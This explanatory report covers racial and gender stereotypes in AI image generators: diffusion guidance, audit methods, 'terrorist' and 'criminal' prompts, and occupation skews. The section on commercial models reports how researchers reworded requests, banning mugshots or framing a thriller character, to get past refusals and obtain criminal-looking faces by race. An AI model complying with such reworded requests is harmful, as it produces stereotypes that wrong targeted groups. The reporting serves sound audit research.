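# Racial and gender stereotypes in AI-generated images, and the risks of using them in justice, education and media

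## How image generators produce a face, and how stereotypes in them are measured

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI model that makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. Well-known examples include OpenAI's GPT Image, Google's Gemini image models and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. People use them to illustrate lessons, news stories and advertisements, and some police forces have used them to picture suspects. Researchers test the generators with audits, producing many images from fixed prompts and counting who appears. Audits have repeatedly found racial and gender stereotypes, even when the prompts mention neither race nor gender. Stereotyped pictures can cause representational harm, which is harm from how a group is portrayed. In policing and the courts, a wrong picture may also affect someone's liberty.

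The prompt "a photo of a person" is neutral, meaning that it names no race, gender or nationality. It also leaves out age, hair, clothing, expression, background and light, so the model has to supply all of these details to produce a photograph. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) gave this prompt 10,000 times to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion). Their software labelled 65% of the people male. It labelled 47% White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian.

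### From noise to a face

SDXL is a diffusion model, a type of model trained on a very large set of images with captions. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion web images, each with the description supplied by its web page. During training, the program adds random noise to an image, anywhere from a light speckle to nearly pure static, and a neural network estimates that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The program then uses the error in the estimate to adjust the network. Over many images, the network learns which pictures tend to go with which words.

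A separate network, the text encoder, converts the caption into numbers for this network. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and the user's prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats. AlDahoul and colleagues used 40 cycles. Different starting noise produces a different person, so auditors can learn little about a generator from one picture and work with hundreds or thousands.

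Pictures made this way often match the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a correction that DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). Their images carried class labels, such as a breed of dog, and during training they blanked out the label at random, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with a label and without. In text-to-image models developers blank out the caption instead. At each step of generation the program obtains both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in its usual form:

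$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t, t \mid y) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t \mid \varnothing) + s \cdot \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t \mid y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, where $\theta$ is everything the network learned in training, and $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ is the corrected estimate that the program uses. $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Values above 1 push the image further towards whatever distinguishes pictures with this prompt from pictures in general. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves the quality of individual images but makes a set of them less diverse.

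That loss of diversity extends to who appears. Roughly, guidance aims at a distribution in which each picture $x$ has the weight $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^s$: how common the picture is in general, times how strongly it suggests the prompt, raised to the power $s$. Suppose, to invent a case, that a model with no prompt draws men and women equally often, and that a picture of a man suggests "engineer" twice as strongly as a picture of a woman. At $s = 1$ the engineers are 67% men. At $s = 3$ the ratio is eight to one and they are 89% men, although the network has learned nothing new in between. (Real generators follow this target only approximately.)

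Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how guidance affects the faces generated for 33 occupations. In FLUX.2, a 2025 model from the German company Black Forest Labs, the share of women varied by 15.9 percentage points on average across five guidance scales. Guidance raised the share of men in 96.2% of tests on male-majority jobs, but raised the share of women in only 39.6% of tests on female-majority jobs. They attribute this difference to FLUX.2 leaning towards women when the prompt is empty, because the guidance formula subtracts the empty-prompt estimate and so pushes the result towards men. The asymmetry shrank when they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", which is decent evidence for this explanation.

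Recent chat-based generators, such as GPT Image and the Gemini image models, work differently, and their makers have only partly described how. A language model reads the conversation, may expand a short request into a long one, and in some systems produces the picture itself, piece by piece, much as it produces text. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) audited one model from each family as a black box, examining only the output.

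### Where skew can enter

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled about 200 million depictions of people in LAION-400M, a web dataset related to the larger LAION-5B. The labels recorded perceived gender and perceived race, the categories that a viewer or a classifier assigns from appearance. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately with crime-related content. The team also found that simple counts of how often men and women appear in images alongside a given term predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, linking much of that bias to the data.

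The text encoder also adds associations. Balestrio cites earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP attaches the label "person" more readily to white and male faces than to others. If so, the prompt "a photo of a person" already favors those faces before noise removal begins. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the picture. In a survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) argue that this compression may discard skin tones and facial features that are rare in the training data. They support this with reasoning rather than a measurement.

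Filtering is better documented. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a part of LAION-5B selected by an automatic "aesthetics predictor". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of that predictor. Among its highest-rated images, captions that mention women were more common than expected by chance, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Woman" or "women" occurred in 15,706 of these captions, "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none. The ratings used to build the predictor came mostly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The audit suggests that not every stage favours men, even though SDXL, a later model, mostly draws men when the prompt asks for a person. Captions are an imperfect guide to pictures, though, because people tend not to mention what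 they take for granted, as Taylor and colleagues note about whiteness.

Developers may also tune a finished model on pictures that users preferred. The model could then reflect those users' taste in faces, as the filter reflected the photographers' taste. This is an inference from the filter, and there is less direct evidence on how this tuning affects race and gender in the images.

In prompt rewriting, the provider's system changes or expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, usually without showing the user. AlDahoul and colleagues used this method to counter stereotypes. GPT-4 checked whether a prompt about a profession left race or gender open, and if it did, the software inserted one at random. A rewriter can also add a stereotype, for instance by turning "a nurse" into "a young woman in scrubs". An auditor who tests a commercial service therefore measures the rewriter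 and the model together.

### Whether the model copies its data

To find out how much of SDXL's skew was already in its training data, AlDahoul and colleagues compared its generated images with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they treat as its training set. White faces made up 63% of the sample but 47% of the generated images, while men made up half of the sample but 65% of the generated people. The model therefore does not simply reproduce the proportions in its training data.

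It is harder to conclude that the model made the stereotypes worse. AlDahoul and colleagues kept only images that matched one of the keywords "face", "person", "child", "woman" and "man", and searching for "woman" and "man" could by itself bring a sample close to gender balance. Their race classifier was also more accurate on generated faces (88%) than on real photographs (78%), so labelling error may explain some of the gap in the White share.

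Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, had already shown how far such a comparison can mislead. They measured amplification for an occupation as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For "engineer" in Stable Diffusion, $G$ was 10 and $T$ was 25, which gives 15 points of amplification. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data 68% of the pictures of female mechanics carried a gender word, against 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. The test prompts carried none. Among the engineer pictures whose captions also carried none, women made up 10%, exactly as in the output, and the amplification vanished. Across 62 occupations the average fell from 12.57 points to 4.35 once the captions resembled the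 prompts. Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike texts, and a smaller part remained. The SDXL comparison has the same weakness, because it sets images selected partly by gender words against a prompt without any.

A generator's settings also affect how skewed its images are. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data with a known skew and found that the same model's images were less skewed than its data at low guidance and more skewed at high guidance. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men among portraits of "a lawyer" ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending only on the number of steps. Few audits explore the effect of settings. AlDahoul and colleagues, for example, used a single guidance scale of 5. A direct check requires a complete run for every combination of prompt, guidance scale and random starting point, as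 *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

### What counts as bias

Smith and colleagues use "bias" only for a measured disparity and "fairness" only for a standard that someone sets. They sort the biases described in the literature into six kinds.

| Kind | What happens | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some groups appear more often than others | An occupation prompt without gender gives mostly one gender |
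| Stereotyping | A group comes with a role or trait that the prompt did not tie to it | "A person stealing" comes out dark-skinned |
| Amplification | Shares move away from those in the training data | "Engineer" gives 10% women against 25% in the data |
| Composition | People in a scene fall into expected roles | "Boy feeding woman" becomes a woman feeding a boy |
| Censorship | Filters block or alter some identities | A system refuses "a person with bipolar disorder" |
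| Fidelity | Errors are more frequent for some groups | White torsos with Black limbs |

The example of amplification is an unfortunate one, because Seshadri and colleagues explained away that same case. Other authors use "amplification" more loosely, for any skew larger than the one in real-world job statistics. Roos and colleagues object that comparing a model's images with job statistics cannot show whether the model amplified the skew in its training data or just repeated it.

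Racial homogenisation is the depiction of members of one racial group as more alike than they are. AlDahoul and colleagues measured it by generating 1,000 images for each race, turning every face into a list of numbers and calculating how similar each was to the others of its group. Counting the images of each group would not detect homogenisation, because a set could include every group in proportion and still show the same bearded man in every image of a Middle Eastern person.

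### How an audit counts faces

An auditor chooses a fixed set of prompts, generates many images for each, finds the faces, assigns each a perceived gender and race, and adds up the results. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the totals. When Balestrio tested GPT Image 1.5, it produced 99% men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

Large audits use software to label the faces. AlDahoul and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled photographs to sort faces into two genders and six races. On real photographs, it identified gender correctly 94% of the time and race 78% of the time. On images generated by SDXL, it scored 100% for gender and 88% for race, but these results were checked against the gender or race named in the prompt, and that test is easier when a generator draws each group in a stereotyped way.

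A generated face has no true race or gender, so the best available check on a label is whether viewers agree. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, human raters disagreed about gender in one of 1,200 images and about ethnicity in 176. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For race, Girrbach and colleagues found a kappa of 0.654 between two people and 0.638 between people and their classifier, so the classifier agreed with people about as well as a second person would. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier and found a kappa of 0.786 between people and 0.715 between people and the classifier. Agreement was only 0.463 for the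 Hispanic category, mostly because of confusion with White.

Counts of perceived gender are therefore reliable as measures of appearance, though they force everyone into two categories. Counts of perceived race can establish a large gap but not a difference of a few percentage points, especially not for Hispanic or Middle Eastern faces.

Some auditors measure skin tone instead. The Fitzpatrick scale originally described how skin reacts to sunlight, and its six types distinguish light skin tones finely but dark ones poorly. The ten-step Monk scale covers dark skin better, but Mucher and colleagues found neighbouring steps hard to tell apart by colour sampling. They measured colour directly in CIELAB, a coordinate system designed to match human colour perception. Lighting and make-up affect all of these methods. Balestrio excluded eyes and lips and corrected for coloured light, but blush on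 women's cheeks still shifted the readings. Skin tone is also a different measure from race. His classifier labelled about 96% of the people from each generator white, but the Gemini images extended well into the middle of the Fitzpatrick scale, while nearly 90% of the GPT images fell into its two lightest types.

### Choosing the comparison

A count becomes a finding of bias only against a comparison distribution, the shares that the auditor expects or wants. Mucher and colleagues express the distance as total variation distance,

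$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of group $x$ in the images and $Q(x)$ its share in the comparison. With only two groups this is simply the gap in the share of either one.

Suppose that 100 images of "an architect" show 30 women and 70 men. All the figures below are invented.

| Comparison distribution | Women in it | Distance | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
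| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points | Too few women |
| National population | 51% | 21 points | Too few women |
| People who work as architects | 28% | 2 points | Close match |
| Training images with "architect" in the caption | 40% | 10 points | Too few women; amplification |
| The same, without gender words in the caption | 31% | 1 point | Close match |

With 100 images, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the difference in the second-to-last row may also be due to chance.

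The right target for a generator can't be determined by calculation. Mucher and colleagues note that about 5% of American lawyers are Black, and leave each school or agency to decide whether a generator should match that figure or depart from it. According to Smith and colleagues, many audits name a target without saying how far a generator may deviate from it before it fails. Workforce figures exist for occupations, but there are no comparable figures for sensitive concepts, which are words such as "criminal" or "terrorist" that carry blame and imply no particular appearance.

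### Four questions about any use

Audits measure images, but the harm a skewed image can do depends on where it is used. Four questions help compare different uses.

1. Do people take the picture as fact? Readers may treat a realistic image beside a news report as a record of the event, and few would treat a cartoon that way.
2. Does it affect an identifiable person? A stereotyped lawyer on a classroom slide misrepresents a group. A generated face on a wanted notice can send the police to somebody's door.
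3. Can someone find the error and undo it? A teacher can replace a slide in a minute, but a witness who has studied a wrong face may be unable to set it aside.
4. How many people see it? A picture in a case file may reach a dozen people and one in a national campaign millions, so that even a slight effect on each viewer could add up.

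## What generators draw when asked for a criminal or a terrorist

An image generator asked for a "criminal" or a "terrorist" has to draw a particular face, though neither word implies one. Since 2022, researchers have tested these prompts, mostly on versions of Stable Diffusion. The models have usually drawn a "terrorist" as a bearded man with brown skin. For "criminal" and related words, they have often drawn Black people or people with dark skin, although this result varies more between models.

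### Early tests

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images of each of ten kinds of people, with prompts that began "a photo of the face of". "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "A thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with features the researchers describe as stereotypically Black. "An illegal person" produced brown faces, which the researchers connect with American ideas about immigrants from Latin America.

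They chose to describe these images rather than count how many showed the stereotype. They wanted to alert people to a risk, and they cite research finding that striking examples do this better than rates. The printed samples show that the stereotype occurs, but not whether it appears in 70 of the 100 images or in all of them.

In a 2023 policy brief, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, the team also describes trying to steer the model away from the stereotype. Requests for terrorist faces "from diverse cultures" still produced mostly darker skin and features associated with the Middle East. The prompt "a white poor person" also produced darker skin, but with blue eyes.

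For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Bloomberg reporters generated 5,100 images with Stable Diffusion and estimated skin colour by averaging pixels. *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*, a summary of the investigation, lists 300 images for each of 14 occupations, which leaves 300 each for "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". Bloomberg found darker skin in more than 80% of the "inmate" images. For "terrorist", the model drew almost only people with dark facial hair, often in religious head coverings, according to the reporters' summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

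### Ten thousand images per word

AlDahoul and colleagues ran a much larger test on SDXL. They generated 10,000 images from a prompt for a close-up photo of "a terrorist" looking at the camera, and did the same for "criminal", "poor", "beautiful", "intelligent", "winner", "parent" and "sibling". Their classifier labelled none of the terrorist images White and most often labelled them Middle Eastern. It labelled most of the images of criminals and poor people Black. White faces dominated the other five sets.

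"Parent" and "sibling" work as controls because neither word should be linked to one race more than another. The prompts were otherwise identical, and both of these words produced mostly White faces, so the shift must come from the words "terrorist" and "criminal."

The classifier mislabels about one SDXL face in eight, but this casts little doubt on the finding that none of the terrorists were White, since random errors would have put at least a few of them in that category. The share of Middle Eastern faces is less certain. This was one of the two categories the classifier identified least accurately in real photographs, and it may be more likely to label a face Middle Eastern if it has a beard.

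### Faces that look alike

SDXL draws much the same man when the user asks for a Middle Eastern person and mentions no crime. In a small sample of such images, AlDahoul and colleagues saw only bearded, brown-skinned men, and women with almost identical skin tones in what appeared to be traditional dress. To compare races, they used the homogenisation measure described earlier. A face-recognition network supplies the list of numbers $v_i$ for image $i$, and the image's score is its average cosine similarity to the others of its race:

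$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images per race, 1,000. The network scores a pair of faces 1 if they are practically identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Middle Eastern faces had the highest average, 0.61, and Latinx faces averaged 0.54. White faces resembled one another the least.

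Some of this gap could come from the measurement. Face-recognition software often works less well on some races than on others, and a network that is bad at telling Middle Eastern faces apart would give them high similarity scores whatever SDXL drew. But the same network gave an average of only 0.41 to Middle Eastern faces from a version of SDXL that the team had fine-tuned on varied photographs. The network can evidently detect differences between such faces, so the measurement is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

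Measuring skin colour alone gives a different result. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL to generate 50 images for each of 93 stigmatised identities, which ranged from psoriasis to a criminal record and included seven ethnic groups. For comparison, they added a prompt for "a person" with no stigma. For each prompt, they measured how far the images' skin tones were from their average using $\Delta E$, which reflects how different two colours look to people. Viewers can hardly see a difference below about 5.

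| Average $\Delta E$ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ethnic groups | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| "A person" | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

In the two older versions, naming an ethnic group made skin tones slightly more uniform. It did not in SDXL, because skin tones there vary little with or without a named group. Middle Eastern faces in SDXL therefore probably resemble each other more in features and beards than in skin colour.

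Homogenisation could make the stereotype about terrorists worse. If the prompts "a Middle Eastern man" and "a terrorist" both produce nearly the same bearded face, an innocent picture of a Middle Eastern man looks like a picture of a terrorist. AlDahoul and colleagues did not measure how much the two sets of images overlap, but they describe them in similar terms.

### Other models and other words

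*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Flux-1, a forerunner of FLUX.2. The study used about 50 images per topic from each model, labelled by people rather than software. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 98% of the "terrorist" images showed Middle Eastern people, 2% showed Black people and none showed White people. The paper says the Middle Eastern share exceeded 90% in both models, but its table for Flux-1 lists 67% Middle Eastern and 33% White. With about 50 images, the margin of error on the 67% is roughly 13 points either way, so Flux-1 did differ from the older model. All the terrorists in both sets were men.

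Both models also drew every "fascist" as White. They seem to have learned a separate look for each ideology, including one in which the extremist is White.

Image generators link Black people with crime less consistently. Porikli and Porikli found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew Black people in 16% of images of approved activities such as studying and in 45% of images of disapproved ones such as fighting. For Flux-1, the figures were 18% for approved activities and 15% for disapproved ones. *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* reports that Black people made up 12.36% of all the images in its test of several Stable Diffusion models, but 25.45% of the images for prompts about violence. Stable Diffusion 3, by contrast, showed White people in 48% of its images of gang violence and Black people in 0.42%.

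Wilson and colleagues found that each successive version of Stable Diffusion gave stigmatised people darker skin, which offers some support for the idea that generators darken the skin of anyone society looks down on. But the two later versions also gave an unspecified "person" darker skin than version 1.5 did. In SDXL, stigmatised people averaged 57.4 on a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), almost the same as the unspecified person's 58.3. The main exception was "working class or poor", at 38.1. The identities connected with crime belong to a group that averaged 55.1, but this group also includes divorced people and teenage parents, so its average is weak evidence about crime.

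Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) looked at crime more directly in *GLEaN*. They used SDXL to generate portraits for 40 descriptions, lined up the eyes, and took the median colour at each point to make one composite face per description. They then matched each composite's skin to the Monk scale, on which higher steps are darker, and used software to estimate how likely the face was to be angry.

| Composite portrait | Monk step | Predicted anger |
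|---|---|---|
| Convict | 9 | 14% |
| Felon | 8 | 80% |
| Gang member | 8 | 57% |
| Drug dealer | 8 | 67% |
| Prisoner | 8 | 91% |
| Lawyer | 6 | 48% |
| Judge | 6 | 0% |
| Doctor | 5 | 18% |

The composite for "inmate" also reached step 8, and all the composites for crime were male. The composite for "deportee" was as dark as the one for "convict", and the one for "immigrant" was as dark as the one for "felon". This fits what Bianchi and colleagues saw for "an illegal person". When Ding and colleagues sorted the descriptions into five social groups, such as criminal and white-collar, the groups accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone.

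A composite doesn't show how much the underlying portraits vary. A middle shade could come from a thousand similar faces or from a mixture of light and dark ones. For example, the composite for "security guard" reached only step 6, the same as "lawyer", but the classifier used by AlDahoul and colleagues labelled 88% of SDXL's security guards Black. The two teams used different prompts and settings, which may explain the conflict. A single composite is therefore weak evidence, but it is hard to attribute to chance that all six words for criminals landed on step 8 or 9. The anger scores are more doubtful because the software may itself label dark faces as angry, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may be biased.

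### Commercial models and their refusals

The audits described so far all tested models that anyone can download. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two commercial ones, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. (Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from faces.) They supplied AI-generated faces and asked the models to make each person look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and either "with a criminal record" or "without a criminal record". The experiment tests whether the models will draw criminality at all and, if they do, whether they give it a recognisable look. It cannot show which race the models choose by default, because every request named one.

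With the first wording, OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of requests to make a face look Black and criminal, and 17.3% of requests to make one look Black and innocent. It refused the criminal version more often for all four groups, but the gap was widest for Black faces. The safeguards may react most strongly to the best-known stereotype, but that is a guess, because OpenAI's filters are not public.

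When the models did comply, they often added mugshot backgrounds and police placards. Datta and colleagues therefore reworded the request to forbid text, placards and the style of a police photograph. They also tried asking for a character in a thriller who turns out at the end to be innocent or to have a criminal record. Over 97% of these revised requests succeeded. Ruling out the mugshot removed most of the refusals, but the models still made people look like criminals.

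The researchers trained an image classifier to tell the criminal faces from the innocent ones, to see whether the criminal faces had a consistent look. If the two sets did not differ, the classifier would be right about 50% of the time.

| Request | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 97% | 83% |
| Revised wording, no mugshots | 86% | 77% |
| Character in a thriller | 87% | 71% |

The margins of error in the last two rows are 10 to 12 points, but all four results are clearly above chance. When the classifier had to separate two halves of the same set, it scored only 43% to 52%. Results for Qwen, an open-weight model, were much weaker, at 54% with the first wording and 61% for the thriller, so image generators do not inevitably give criminals a distinct look.

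It is unclear which differences the classifier detected. In a parallel experiment, the same team asked for faces that looked "gay" or "straight" and checked whether background or facial expression explained the result. Accuracy stayed at 85% when they cropped the images to the face, but fell to 72% when they tested only neutral expressions. They report no such checks for criminality, so the models may have changed the facial features or only the expression and clothing.

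In the parallel experiment, OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30% of the requests that combined a race with a sexual orientation, depending on the set of faces, even after five tries. It often refused a request and then accepted the identical one. It was more likely to refuse for "gay" than for "straight", and for Asian and Hispanic faces than for Black and White ones. Gemini refused about one request in a thousand at most. With photographs of 100 real people, OpenAI's model refused 21% of requests and Gemini 3%. Both models refused far more often when asked to guess sexual orientation than when asked to draw it. When the researchers showed them two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, both refused more than 90% of the time.

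Datta and colleagues ran the main experiments in December 2025 and January 2026, and informal repeats up to the end of August gave similar results. Newer models such as GPT Image 2 may behave differently.

### Do the pictures reflect reality?

One defence of these images is that if some groups make up a large share of prisoners or terrorists, an accurate generator should often draw members of those groups.

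The defence that these images reflect reality is most plausible for "inmate", because prisons count their inmates. Bloomberg reported that more than 80% of the inmates Stable Diffusion generated had darker skin, and that people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. Stable Diffusion probably did exaggerate, but by less than those two figures suggest. American statistics often record Hispanic origin separately from race, which puts many Hispanic prisoners in the White category. When Hispanic prisoners are counted as a separate group, White people are a minority in American prisons. The comparison also treats skin tone and race as equivalent, although many Hispanic people have light skin. The prompt named no country either, so a user in Poland or Japan, where prisoners look quite different, gets the same faces.

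Images of a "criminal" are harder to check against real figures because the word does not specify which offenders to count, and different counts would give different racial shares. Prison figures cover only people who were caught and imprisoned, and a count on any given day includes disproportionately many people serving long sentences. These figures leave out somebody who evades taxes or drives drunk and pays a fine.

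The defence fails for "terrorist" even without statistics. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and the gunman who killed 51 at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 are both White men convicted of terrorism. No count that includes them can produce a White share of zero. Recent deaths from terrorism worldwide are concentrated in the Sahel region of Africa, yet only 2% of the terrorists generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were Black.

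The models also differ from one another, so they can't all be reflecting the facts about crime. Flux-1 draws a third of its terrorists as White, SDXL draws none as White, and Stable Diffusion 3 reverses the pattern for gang violence. The models more likely reflect web pictures and captions, where Girrbach and colleagues found the same link between crime and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern.

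Even accurate training data would not guarantee accurate pictures, because guidance can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose that a country's criminals come from two groups, 60% from one and 40% from the other, that the training pictures match this exactly, and that the model draws both groups equally often without a prompt. The ratio between the groups is then 3 to 2, and guidance roughly raises it to the power of the guidance scale. At a scale of 5, which AlDahoul and colleagues used, the first group's share rises to 88%. At 8, which Ding and colleagues used, it reaches 96%.

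Images that show the correct share of criminals from a minority can still mislead viewers, who seldom ask what that share is. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 belong to a minority, and 50 of the 100 people with a conviction are from that minority. A generator that showed half of the town's criminals as members of the minority would be accurate. But 95% of the minority have no conviction, and someone who learns from the images what a criminal looks like will apply that to people in the street.

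Bianchi and colleagues argue that a trait unrelated to appearance cannot be pictured without dangerous assumptions, so the request itself can do harm. This seems right for a portrait of "a criminal", where only the face can convey the meaning. It applies less to "inmate", because a uniform and a cell can show that status whatever the person looks like. The argument also counts against balancing the images by race. A set of terrorists in equal shares from six races would no longer single out one group, but it would not match any real population, and a user who needs one picture would still get one face. Illustrators can avoid the choice by asking for a courtroom, a cell door or a damaged building, with no suspect in view.

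## Gender and race in pictures of jobs and of unspecified people

Newer image generators do not reliably stereotype less than older ones. Some draw more women in jobs that women mostly do, and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's model from 2023, drew men and women about equally often in one large audit. In others, a new skew has replaced an old one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew a woman nearly every time it was prompted for an unspecified person. Most models still draw mainly white people.

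### Early occupation tests

Bianchi and colleagues also tested ten occupations on the early version of Stable Diffusion that produced their "terrorist" and "thug" pictures. They generated 100 faces for each occupation and compared them with American workforce figures for 2021. By their count, 99% of the "software developer" faces were white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. Every image of a housekeeper, nurse or flight attendant showed a woman.

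The images did not always skew in the same direction as the workforce. In the United States, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model associated whiteness with prestige.

The researchers labeled the images using CLIP, the model that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They averaged CLIP's numerical descriptions of real photographs for each race and gender, then assigned each generated face to the nearest average. This method records which average is nearest but not by how much, so a set of faces that are all slightly closer to the white average would count as 100% white. The printed samples of software developers show almost only pale men, so the direction of the result is reliable, but the exact figure of 99% is less so.

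### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion were fairer. They chose 20 occupations and wrote five prompts for each, such as "a headshot of a firefighter". They then generated 20 images per prompt with each of four versions released between 2022 and 2024, for a total of 8,000 images. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the people as male.

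Gupta and Brown chose a balanced set of 20 jobs, in which women's share of the American workforce averages about 50%. The result therefore can't be explained by a predominance of male-dominated jobs.

They used two measures. The stereotype score is the distance from equal shares, and the amplification gap is the distance from the workforce:

$$S = |M - 50| \qquad\qquad D = F_{\text{images}} - F_{\text{workforce}}$$

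Here $M$ is the percentage of images that show men, and each $F$ is a percentage of women. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the gap is 22 − 82 = −60 points. (Gupta and Brown print −62, so one of their figures is slightly off.)

The two measures can disagree sharply about the same pictures, as these examples from their data show.

| Job and version | Women in workforce | Women in images | Stereotype score | Amplification gap |
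|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker, 2.1 | 4% | 0% | 50 | −4 |
| Programmer, SDXL | 22% | 3% | 47 | −19 |
| Social worker, 2.1 | 82% | 22% | 28 | −60 |
| Nurse, 1.5 | 87% | 65% | 15 | −22 |
| Teacher, 3 Medium | 74% | 55% | 5 | −19 |

Images of construction workers get the worst possible stereotype score, although they nearly match the actual workforce. Images of social workers score much better but differ much more from the actual workforce. Despite its name, the amplification gap does not compare the images with the training data.

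Some of the workforce figures are also uncertain. The 46% share of women given for "cleaner" combines janitors (about 29% women) with housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). The images showed 8–20% women, a lower share than in either group.

The next table compares the four versions. The two rows on types of job are calculated from Gupta and Brown's averages.

| | 1.5 | 2.1 | SDXL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
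| Men, all jobs | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Men, ten traditionally male jobs | 94% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Men, ten traditionally female jobs | 60% | 59% | 66% | 45% |
| Average stereotype score | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Average amplification gap | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| White people | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

The gender skew rose up to SDXL and then fell on all three measures. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew the fewest men, but its stereotype score is no better than version 1.5's. It improved on SDXL almost entirely by drawing more women in jobs such as teacher and social worker. Traditionally male jobs stayed about 95% male, and the share of men among pilots rose to 98%, from 80–88% in the earlier versions. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium therefore matches the workforce more closely partly because it separates men's jobs from women's jobs more sharply.

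Gupta and Brown also made 100 images with GPT-image-1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Men appeared in about 70% of the images, which covered five jobs, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions. This is only weak evidence that GPT-image-1 is fairer. Gupta and Brown used only one prompt wording and 20 images per job, so the margin of error for one job is about 20 points. They also chose the five jobs on which Stable Diffusion was most stereotyped, so almost any other model would look better on them.

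### Women counted as men

Software usually labels gender well, but DeepFace often mistakes generated women for men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated faces from prompts that named a gender and checked whether three programs identified it. DeepFace labelled nearly all the men correctly, but only 51.1% of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 76.5% of those from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. FairFace labelled 96.8% and 99.8% of the same women correctly, respectively.

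DeepFace's errors also depended on how a woman looked. Among the women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it recognised 68.7% of the "happy" ones and 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. It did worst on Black women.

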